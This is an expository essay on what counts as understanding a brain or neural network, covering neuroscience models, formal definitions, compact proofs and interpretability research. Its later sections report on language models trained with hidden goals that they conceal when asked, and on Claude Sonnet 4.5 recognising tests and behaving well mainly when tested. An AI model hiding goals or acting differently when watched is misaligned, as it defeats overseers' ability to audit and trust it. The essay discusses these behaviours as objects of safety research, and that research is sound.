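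Katharina Dobs of Justus Liebig University Giessen and her colleagues have used a network to ask why the human brain has areas that respond mainly to faces. The Transmitter reports that their network had more than 100 million adjustable numbers and learned to recognise 450 types of object and 1,700 celebrities. When the researchers disabled parts of it, they found that some units mattered only for faces and others only for objects, while damage to an early layer harmed both equally. The researchers had not programmed it to treat faces differently. When they trained a network on food as well, they found separate food units, which they had not expected because nobody knew of a food area in the visual cortex. Other teams have since found such areas in people.

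The food result is impressive because it is about how the brain is organised and couldn't have come from fitting a weighted sum to recordings. The conclusion about faces is less secure. Dobs and her colleagues inferred that the brain must acquire its face areas through experience, but the network shows only that experience *can* be enough, so babies' brains might still be partly prepared for faces at birth.

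Evelina Fedorenko and Eghbal Hosseini at MIT found a pattern in language models that fits the landscape picture. The models matched human responses to sentences that they represented similarly to one another, but none matched human responses to sentences that they represented differently. Perhaps every system that masters the task ends up with certain features, while other features vary from one system to the next. If so, a network's good overall score doesn't show that the brain shares its peculiarities.

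At a New York University workshop in March 2023, Grace Lindsay proposed calling this kind of work "neural systems understanding". She thinks the parts of neuroscience, AI, psychology and linguistics that study such systems now have goals and methods so similar that they could become one field. She expects neuroscience to gain the most, because after more than a century it still lacks a general theory of the brain. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly told The Transmitter that neuroscience tends to describe the brain, and that theories from machine learning could help explain why the brain works as it does.

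The Transmitter notes that networks that predict brain activity are often as opaque as the brain. So far, researchers have mainly gained a system on which they can do experiments that would be impossible in a person. These experiments help them answer more questions, but they still need to turn the answers into a brief description of what the system computes and how.

### Explaining why a computation is worth doing

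The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) argues in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* that some explanations based on *efficient coding* aren't causal. They account for what nerve cells compute by showing that it is an efficient way to handle information, which doesn't require matching a model's parts to the brain's.

A standard example is *normalisation*, in which each cell's input is divided by the combined input of a group of cells. In a simple form, with inputs *D* and a constant σ,

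response of cell *i* = *D*ᵢ / (σ + sum of all the *D*s)

If σ is 1 and two cells receive inputs of 3 and 6, their responses are 0.3 and 0.6. If the inputs become ten times as strong, 30 and 60, the responses are about 0.33 and 0.66. Nerve cells have a maximum firing rate, and normalisation lets them signal, over a wide range of input strengths, that one input is twice the other.

Different biological circuits can perform this division. A detailed description of one circuit wouldn't explain why the others compute the same thing, but the argument from efficiency applies to all of them. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it shows that a computation is a good solution to a problem the brain faces. This supports the description standard, especially Marr's top level, which concerns what a system computes and why. It doesn't help much with questions about what would happen if a particular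 cell died.

Wajnerman Paz (2017) replies that such explanations are compatible with some general claims about mechanisms, though he grants that neuroscience needs more than one kind of explanation. This seems right, because the division has to happen somewhere, and anyone who wants to know how a drug will affect it has to find out where.

Olshausen and Field, whose work Cao and Yamins discuss, trained a simple network to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible, and it developed patterns much like Gabor filters. Efficiency therefore seems to be part of why V1 cells prefer edges. But deeper networks trained to recognise objects predict V1 better, so V1 probably also has to serve the areas that come after it.

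### When better predictions cost understanding

In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) argues that the most accurate models of the brain now contribute less to understanding than older, cruder ones did. One of her cases is the motor cortex, which helps control movement. Engineers place electrodes there so that paralysed people can move a cursor or a robotic arm. A program called a decoder works out the intended movement from the recordings.

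An early decoder, from 1986, represents each cell by an arrow pointing in the cell's preferred direction. It weights each arrow by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one, then adds the arrows. Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and the person intends to move to the right at 30 degrees above the horizontal. The weights are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. A negative weight reverses an arrow, so the total is 1.73 to the right and 1 upwards, which is 30 degrees above the horizontal, as intended.

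This decoder is easy to understand, but it assumes that cells follow the cosine rule exactly and that their preferred directions are evenly spread. Neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false. For example, if we add a second cell that prefers up, the total becomes 1.73 to the right and 1.5 upwards, and the decoder points 41 degrees above the horizontal. When people control a cursor in real time, their brains learn to compensate for this kind of error. Later decoders are more accurate but harder to understand.

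Chirimuuta concludes that scientists can gain understanding from models that aren't literally true. Like de Regt, she counts a model as successful if scientists can tell roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. Her view still requires something people can grasp, as the description standard does, but it requires less accuracy.

Her examples show a trend, but they don't rule out a model that is both accurate and easy to grasp. Accuracy also matters for understanding the old decoder. People who know that the favourite directions are unevenly spread can predict when the decoder will go wrong and in which direction, so they understand the motor cortex better than people who know only the simple rule.

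The argument has continued over Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted*, which warns against taking simplified models of the brain literally. Figdor published a commentary on the book titled *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* Kaplan and Craver's requirement suggests a partial answer to her question, since a model that leaves things out can still be right about the parts and causes it keeps.

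### Different questions about the same network

Some of this disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Thompson distinguishes explanations of how a system's parts produce something from explanations of how the system came to be that way. For example, we can explain how someone recognises a friend by what the person's brain cells do in the half second after they see the face, or by the earlier learning that prepared those cells. Neuroscientists usually want the first kind of explanation, while people who explain a network by its training offer the second, which helps explain why they find each other's answers unsatisfying.

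She also discusses *minimal models*, which explain why very different systems behave alike. Nerve cells with different molecular parts can respond to an electric current in the same way, and mathematicians can reduce the detailed models of all these cells to a single simple one. This simple model briefly describes the whole class of cells and shows which differences between them don't matter.

Thompson thinks that Lillicrap and Kording's demand for compactness concerns whether people can use a theory, not whether it explains anything. An explanation sent by aliens could be true even if no human could follow it. For her, an explanation succeeds if it gives a true answer to a why-question and states which systems the answer covers. She treats ease of understanding as a constraint on the search for such answers, not its goal. Her view is closer to the question standard than to the description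 standard, but she wants a scientific community to keep adding questions, so answering a list fixed in advance wouldn't be enough.

Colaço and colleagues think the question "Do networks explain the visual system?" is badly posed. They want people to say what they mean by "explain", what they want to explain, which features of the model they attribute to the brain, and how much of an explanation they expect from one model. A network might help to explain object recognition but not colour vision. Colaço and colleagues, who include Craver, accept that a network can contribute to an explanation without being a complete one.

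They also distinguish two things that people may fail to understand, the network itself and the mapping from the network to the brain. Even if researchers had a short, accurate description of everything a vision network does, they might not know why a particular weighted sum of its units predicts a particular cell in IT. Better methods for interpreting networks would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

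### Whose understanding?

Colaço and colleagues also ask *to whom* an explanation must be intelligible. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni had raised a similar issue in a 2018 blog post, *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* He observes that neuroscientists say both that the field knows almost nothing about the brain and that they personally know quite a lot about it. He suspects that the real obstacle is how much one person can hold in mind.

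He asks us to suppose that we now know a thousandth of all there is to know about the brain. To learn the rest in 200 years, our knowledge would have to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year, which seems feasible. But no individual could absorb it all. Scientists would go on asking questions that others in the field had already answered, because the answers wouldn't be in their heads in the right form.

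Yarkoni's main example is the *default mode network*, a set of brain regions that become more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. Researchers have linked it to memories of one's own life, thoughts about other people, plans and worries. Most of them would say nobody knows what the network does, but Yarkoni thinks they already have the answer: it supports the things people tend to think about at rest. Those who want a single underlying function may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

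He compares this to general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have long looked for the single ability responsible. But if there were 100 independent abilities, and each test drew equally on a random 50, two tests would share about 25. Their scores would then have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5, even though there is no general ability.

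The field might already understand the default mode network by the question standard, at least for questions about which kinds of thought go with its activity. It doesn't understand the network by the description standard, and Yarkoni thinks it never will. He imagines a superintelligent machine of the 23rd century explaining its own mind to a neuroscientist. The machine describes how its network grew and what limited it, and repeatedly tells the neuroscientist, who keeps asking for the core principle, that there isn't one.

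Later writers suggest ways around the problem Yarkoni raises, though they weren't replying to him. Thompson points out that people can speak of a whole group achieving understanding. Both she and Colaço and colleagues note that ideas that baffle one generation can seem obvious to the next. Cao and Yamins propose giving individuals tools to query an explanation they couldn't hold in their heads.

Such tools would address a weakness in the claim that the field already has its answers. Yarkoni admits that he probably couldn't piece some of them together even with a library of everything neuroscientists know. The question standard requires *quick* answers. If it takes years to assemble an answer from thousands of papers, the field doesn't understand the matter by that standard either, even though the papers contain every fact needed.

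His doubt about unifying theories is stronger for intelligence than for the default mode network. For intelligence, the arithmetic shows that the correlations would appear without any common cause. He has no comparable calculation for the brain regions and observes only that scientists picked them out by one particular comparison. The regions may have no single function, or nobody may have found it yet.

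## Can one definition join the two standards?

An obvious way to deal with both the answer sheet and the Go machine is to require a short account that also yields quick answers. Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding has this form, but nobody could use it to calculate a score for a particular chip or network. Since 2021, researchers in neuroscience and AI safety have proposed versions exact enough to prove theorems about or to test on a computer. The researchers disagree about what has to be short and what somebody must be able to do with it.

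### Repairs from a short program

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, start from Lazebnik's idea that people who understand a system can fix it. They describe reverse engineering as "faithful summarization". A summary is faithful, in their sense, if someone can use it to find the smallest change that makes the system behave as they want. Their definition has five parts:

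1. **The system** is a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node holds a symbol, such as a number. At every tick of a clock, it computes a new symbol from its own, those of the nodes that connect to it and sometimes a piece of the input. Some of the nodes are outputs.
2. **An intervention** changes what one node computes at one tick.
3. **The goals** are a list of classes of input-output behaviour. One class might contain every behaviour in which an addictive drug gives no reward, and any member of the class will do.
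4. **The agent** is a person or machine that claims to understand the system. The agent gets a complete description of the system and the list of goals, and writes a program of at most *M* bits.
5. **The test** is to give the program one of the goals. The program may try out up to *Q* sets of interventions and find out whether each achieves a goal. It must then return the smallest set that achieves the goal it was given, or report that no set of *L* or fewer interventions will.

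The length limit is meant to stop the agent from storing the result of every possible set of interventions. Requiring the smallest set stops the agent from replacing the whole system with a new one, which it could do without knowing how the old one worked.

One of their examples is a network that carries out the Fast Fourier Transform. With eight input values, it has four columns of eight nodes, and each node sends its value to two nodes in the next column. A change to a node in the last column therefore affects one output, a change one column back affects two, then four, and a change in the first column affects all eight. Each goal is to alter a certain set of outputs and leave the rest alone, with a single intervention. The agent's program works like this:

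1. Count the outputs in the set. If the number isn't a power of two, report that there is no solution.
2. If the number is 2ᵏ, start at any of those outputs and go back *k* columns.
3. Try a change at that node. If it alters exactly the right outputs, return the node. If not, report that there is no solution.

Suppose the outputs are numbered from the top and the last connections join neighbouring rows. To alter outputs 1 to 4, the program goes back two columns and succeeds. To alter only outputs 1 and 3, it goes back one column, finds that a change there alters outputs 1 and 2, and reports failure. A single intervention can achieve only 15 of the 255 possible goals. The program needs memory proportional to the number of outputs, while the number of possible goals roughly doubles with each extra output.

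This program is short because its author knew something about the network's layout, but a length limit doesn't guarantee such knowledge. In another example, a small network delivers two bits to two destinations, and there are only three goals: change what arrives at the first destination, at the second, or at both. Gurushankar and Grover set *M* to the length of a program that returns the right intervention for each goal. An answer sheet listing the three interventions would qualify. Their definition excludes answer sheets only if the list of goals is long compared with *M*.

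Gurushankar and Grover's toy version of the brain's reward circuit is a better argument for asking about interventions. In it, a "hotspot" strengthens the response to a reward, a "coldspot" weakens it, and both send signals to two other brain regions. Suppose the hotspot's signal is 10 and a doctor wants both regions to end up with 8. If each region subtracts the coldspot's signal from the hotspot's, both need a coldspot signal of 2, and one intervention at a common source is enough. If one region divides by the coldspot's signal instead, it needs 1.25 while the other still needs 2, so the doctor may have to intervene in two places. Because the coldspot weakens the response in both cases, someone who knows only which parts strengthen or weaken others can't tell the cases apart. Gurushankar and Grover think knowledge of the real reward network is still at about that stage.

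### Rice's theorem and the limits of a general method

Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no algorithm can supply such a program for every system if the nodes can hold infinitely many different symbols, such as all the fractions. These systems can imitate any computer program, so a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 applies to them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

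The reason is that such an algorithm could also tell whether any given program *P* ever stops, and no algorithm can do that. Suppose that a program that runs for ever lacks the property, and that some program *T* has it. Write a new program that first runs *P* and then does whatever *T* does. If *P* stops, the new program behaves like *T* and has the property. If *P* never stops, the new program lacks it. (If programs that run for ever have the property, the same trick works with a *T* that lacks it.)

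Suppose an algorithm could reverse engineer every system. We could give it any system and ask the program it produced for the smallest set of interventions that leads to a certain class of behaviour. If the answer were "none needed", the system would already behave that way, and otherwise it wouldn't. We could then decide a property of behaviour for every system, which Rice's theorem rules out.

The result holds even if *M* is infinite, so the task would remain impossible without the demand for brevity. But the result assumes that *Q* is zero. One trial of the unaltered system would be enough to answer the question on which the proof depends, so the result doesn't cover versions of the definition that allow trials, including the one in the Fourier example.

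Rice's theorem doesn't cover finite systems either. Gurushankar and Grover point out that if the nodes can hold only finitely many symbols, an algorithm exists that always finds the right answer. The 6502 is finite in this sense, and so is a trained network whose numbers have a fixed number of digits. But there can still be far too many states to check in practice, so for real chips, brains and networks, results about polynomial time such as Ramaswamy's are more informative than Rice's theorem. Neither kind of result rules out understanding a particular system.

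### Shorter proofs of a network's accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding by how short a proof someone can give that a network performs well. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of steps in the calculation. Anyone can prove in no steps that the accuracy is at least zero or, with enough time, find the exact accuracy by running the network on every input. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove a high accuracy in far fewer steps than running every input takes.

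Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. They all seemed to work the same way. The attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and the network copies whatever it attends to.

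The researchers devised 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees. These are the average results for three of them:

| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic steps | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | How the network's parts combine | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

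The cubic proof is shorter because it covers many inputs at once. In the input 9, 40, 22, 13, for example, the largest number (40) and the last one (13) have special roles. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on inputs that mix 40 and 13 with 9, and on inputs that mix them with 22, it must be right on this input too. They therefore need to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The sub-cubic proofs also treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group, because the network gives them little attention. Wherever a proof skips a detail like this, it has to assume the least favourable case, which weakens the guarantee.

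Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully if the assumptions behind a proof were right. Brute force leaves about a billion, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each input, while the cubic proof leaves about 16,000. Longer proofs generally left more unexplained, which supports the idea that a short proof requires a compact account of the network.

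A long proof or a weak guarantee is much poorer evidence that an account is bad. One matrix in the attention mechanism is the product of several others and closely fits a very simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, the errors were small, but the proof had to allow for the possibility that they would all add up. This made the guarantee worthless, even though the errors don't add up this way in the actual networks. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't. If so, the problem will probably get worse in networks with more layers, and a correct account of a large network could score close to zero.

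Compact proofs have been useful for comparing rival explanations of the same network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine rearrangements. For example, a network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and has to work out the effect of doing one after the other. Two groups of researchers had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Their own explanation, which draws on both, guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and the calculation was three times faster than brute force.

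That is a modest gain, and a cleverer proof might have worked with one of the older explanations. But nobody could have got the result by overstating how good an explanation was, because Wu and colleagues require the guarantee to be valid whatever explanation the checking program receives. Writing in the explanation that the network is 95 per cent accurate would not be enough.

According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the Pizza account of modular addition by Zhong and colleagues had a similar weakness. They had described the middle of one network by going through every input, which gives a description no shorter than what it describes. The later paper found that the units in that part of the network approximate an area by adding up many slices, as in numerical integration, and used this to bound the network's error much more quickly.

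### Estimating behaviour without sampling

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates that are right in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group that funded their project, has taken this approach and compares its estimates with random sampling. To find out how often a network is right, most people would run it on random inputs and count the correct answers. With *N* inputs, the squared error of this estimate is, on average, the variance of the network's output divided by *N*.

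The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that somebody with a good enough explanation of a network can always do at least as well *without* sampling. An estimator receives the weights, an explanation and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its result must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The explanation may be about as long as the weights themselves, and people needn't be able to read it. Without a further requirement, it could just contain the true average. To prevent this, the Center adds a random part to the question, which nobody knows when the explanation is written, and requires the estimates to be good on average over all such questions.

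The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it must reason from the network's structure. Suppose a network has *n* yes-or-no inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs checked. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator may adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs, which gives 100/2ⁿ. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

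That rule would be perverse in most of science, but the Center wants to estimate the chance of rare disasters that may never turn up in a sample. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas sampling without that knowledge would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

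The best results so far are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, summarise the activity in each layer by its averages, how pairs of units vary together, and further statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. They then calculate from the weights how each layer changes these statistics. In networks 256 units wide, the method was about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was also good at rare events. With roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000.

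A network with random weights, though, has no learned algorithm to explain. The method's guarantees don't extend to trained networks, whose weights have structure that the estimator would need as input. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

In January 2026, the Center published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes what happened when researchers tried to explain three of them, all trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

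| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Estimate far cheaper than sampling; fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Estimate roughly matches sampling; "more-or-less" understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that matches sampling; not understood |

With two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second-largest is the smaller. The ten-weight network chooses by the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, knowing which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger is enough to show that the sign is always right. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only when *x*₀ and *x*₁ are almost equal. The share of such cases is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000, which is very close to the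 measured error rate.

The Center has a stricter test for *full* understanding, called surprise accounting, which resembles the two-part code. One adds the bits of information in every fact about the weights that had to be checked for the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain in the network's accuracy. The total should be no more than the bits of selection used to choose the weights during training. For the ten-weight network, the researchers checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the signs and sizes of weights, four about which coefficient was larger, and two near-equalities worth 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. They think it plausible that training had to supply about that much, but they have no independent measurement.

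The 432-weight network is the most instructive case because the researchers found what looks like the beginning of a short description. One of its hidden units holds the largest number seen so far, leaving out the latest. Others hold the maximum with a different number left out. The researchers built their own network on this principle, with 22 hidden units, and it was 99 per cent accurate. But they could explain only five of the trained network's 16 hidden units this way, and couldn't derive its 95.3 per cent accuracy from their account. Someone who stopped at "it compares maxima that leave out one number" might well have thought they had met the description standard.

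The Center has made this network an open challenge. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described matching sampling on such small models as surprisingly difficult.

For some networks, we may be unable to find an explanation from the weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can quickly learn anything from its code except how it behaves. Someone could scramble a network in the same way. The Center therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study the recipe.

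### What is short, and what somebody still has to choose

| | Minimal interventions | Compact proofs | Mechanistic estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be short | The program that finds the interventions | The proof, measured in steps | The calculation; the explanation may be as long as the weights |
| What must be answered | What is the smallest change that produces a desired behaviour? | On what share of inputs is the network certain to be right? | What is the network's average output, for a question chosen at random? |
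| What counts as cheating | Storing all the answers, or replacing the whole system | Relying on anything unproved, such as a claim about the accuracy | Storing the answer, or assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones |

The minimal-interventions definition requires somebody to choose the goals and the three limits, and an answer sheet meets the definition if *M* is large enough. Somebody also has to decide that fewer interventions are better. That preference makes sense for a surgeon, but Gurushankar and Grover themselves see no natural reason for it in artificial networks, where changing a thousand weights is as easy as changing one.

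People who use compact proofs have to choose which inputs matter, what counts as good performance, and how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues don't say whether a guarantee of 95.3 per cent in 34 million steps shows more understanding than one of 70.2 per cent in 2 million, and their framework gives no way to decide. The Alignment Research Center's test doesn't specify which average to estimate or over which inputs, and the center's researchers have to judge what is mechanistic.

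All three definitions require answers within a limit on some resource, so they do combine brevity with answering questions. But none requires that anyone can say what the algorithm is. A compact proof comes closest, because Gross and colleagues had to work out how their networks find the largest number before they could write the shorter proofs. Gurushankar and Grover's program could be short and still unreadable. The Center acknowledges this in *AlgZoo*, describing its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

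## Which standard do studies of today's AI systems apply?

In *Challenge*, DanielFilan (2021) dared readers of the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, to learn everything that the best Go program has learned about Go. The best public one was KataGo, which combines a trained network with a search through possible moves. Anyone who succeeded should be able to say how the program would respond to a new strategy, such as copying its moves, without playing the game. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like it, without copying all the numbers in its network.

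Predicting the response to a new strategy is a test under the question standard. Rewriting the program from scratch comes closer to the description standard, because it requires knowing an algorithm. DanielFilan listed both as consequences of knowing what the program knows, but commenters on *Challenge* disagreed about what would count as success.

One of them, interstice, thought that writing such a program was probably impossible. Much of what the network has learned might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, and there is no reason for the weights to be compressible if they are simply the ones that best predict the winner. Chess endgame tables, which give the result of every position with only a few pieces left, seemed to interstice an even clearer case, because it was unclear what understanding such a table would mean beyond understanding the algorithm that builds it. Paul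 Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that the tables are fairly straightforward if one wants only a "question-answerer" that can report any information in the model, such as that a given position is a win for White.

Another commenter, gjm, agreed that success was roughly impossible if one person had to hold everything in their head in a form that let them play as the program does, but thought it might be possible if people had a procedure for explaining any single decision in terms they could follow, as long as the explanations fitted together. Nisan also preferred a system that answers questions, and wondered whether the program's knowledge could be compressed into a year-long course for professional players.

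DirectedEvolution tried to write the examination, which would require candidates to predict every move the Go program makes. Candidates could do that by running a second copy or tracing through the source code by hand, so the rules had to forbid both. They eventually had to forbid all automation, because any system that predicts the moves accurately is in effect a Go program. Candidates would then have to predict moves on random positions using only their own brains, which is harder than playing superhuman Go because they have to match the program's moves, not just win. DanielFilan would have allowed help from a program that candidates had written themselves, provided it wasn't just a copy. He said he had intended for people to come up with a satisfactory way to make the goal exact.

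### Finding a planted goal

Researchers have since set much smaller tests, often with a single question. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes one by Marks and colleagues, who trained a language model to have a hidden goal. Other researchers, who did not know the goal, then tried to find it. In exercises like this, called auditing games, only the organisers know the right answer at the start, so the auditors can't pass by repeating an answer they were given.

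*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a standard test of this kind, built from 56 language models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent audits the models, and the researchers vary the tools it can use. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide range of prompts for the model being audited, so the agent could learn a lot without examining that model's internals.

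The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession also made the audits harder. This limits what a good score means for a model outside the test, because its faults weren't planted and nobody can tell which of the 56 models it most resembles.

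An agent that names the planted behaviour has met the question standard, at least for the one question it was given. It has made little progress towards the description standard, because answers to prompts reveal only input-output behaviour, and two models could hide the same loyalty using different algorithms. A developer deciding whether to release a model may not care which algorithm it uses. But a developer who has tried to train the loyalty away will want to know whether training removed it or only stopped the model from showing it.

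### Asking a second model

An auditor can also examine the model's activations, the numbers its units pass on while it processes a text. These numbers mean very little to a person who reads them, so in *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about them.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers run the original model on a text and take the activations, a list of numbers **v**, from one of its layers. They then write a question for the oracle with a placeholder in it, and add **v** to the oracle's own activations **h** at that point:

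**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|

Here |**v**| is the length of **v**. Dividing by it and multiplying by |**h**| gives the added vector the same length as the vector of activations already there. The rest of the question is in ordinary words, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about what instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after. They then tested the oracles on models that had learned secrets and had not been used in the oracles' training.

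| What the model has learned | Oracle's accuracy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| To hint at a word without ever saying it | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside |
| To follow a coded instruction without revealing it | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside |
| Facts about invented people, such as a favourite food | About 14% | About 5% for a model without the oracle training |

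These are good results for such a simple method, since earlier methods needed a procedure designed separately for each task. But the oracle finds the secret word only 21 per cent of the time. The figure for invented people comes from models with public weights, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Nobody knows how high the score could go, because the facts may not be firmly present in the activations. The models that had learned these facts answered over 80 per cent of open questions about them, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

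The researchers could calculate these scores only because they had chosen the secrets. Someone who asks an oracle whether an ordinary model is planning to deceive its users has no known answer to compare with the oracle's. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and did not learn to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

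A correct answer can still mislead because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. For example, an oracle asked whether a model has classified a film review as favourable could reconstruct the review and judge it directly. Its answer would be right even if the model had not identified the reviewer's opinion. The test with invented people avoids this problem by giving the model only a name, so the favourite food appears nowhere in the text.

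The paper proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers at once, among other changes. Another remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that mostly agree. That should remove random guesses, but not mistakes or omissions that the oracle repeats every time. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), further training can cause an oracle to miss particular concepts even when they are present in the activations. A "no" from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

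Oracles come close to the question-answerer that Christiano had in mind, though they are far less reliable. They do nothing to meet the description standard, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they give up an understanding of mechanisms to get a simple way to ask questions. An oracle is itself a trained network about as large as the one it is used to study, and nobody can briefly describe how either network produces its outputs.

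### Judging interpretability by results

Neel Nanda's study of modular addition is one of the best examples of a short description, but the team he now leads at Google DeepMind no longer aims for complete descriptions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argued that researchers should test their work on *proxy tasks*, which are concrete tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal.

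The team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, was part of the reason. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, in the hope that each pattern means something to a person. The team measured how closely the patterns matched the activations and how few of them each approximation used. These figures improved, but nobody could say what a given error implied about how well people understood the network. The team learned more by trying the method on specific tasks. For example, it predicted that classifiers built from the patterns would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The patterns were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

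Google DeepMind takes its main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

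The researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. They got an answer that the test alone hadn't revealed, but they altered the model to get it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a core difficulty with such work is ensuring that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. The work also falls far short of the description standard, because the researchers could weaken the model's awareness of tests but couldn't say how it recognises a test or by what steps that changes its choice.

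A proxy task can also be a poor substitute for the real goal. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss a careful liar. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and calls the whole approach of measuring progress by proxy tasks "quietly broken", though it acknowledges the appeal to people who worry about safety and think time is short.

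A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing research for its likely impact steers people away from deep discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks small improvements can reduce the risks should usually prefer them.

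The Google DeepMind team does allow research driven by curiosity, so the comparison with Newton is a little unfair. It asks only that researchers set a time limit and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. The task can be a prediction that might turn out false, which most scientists would want anyway. The team aims for two weeks in its own work, though it says the ideal time varies for others. Two weeks seems short for finding an explanation like the one Nanda and his colleagues found for modular addition.

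### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks that people can describe. In ordinary networks, nearly every unit connects to many others. The team trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

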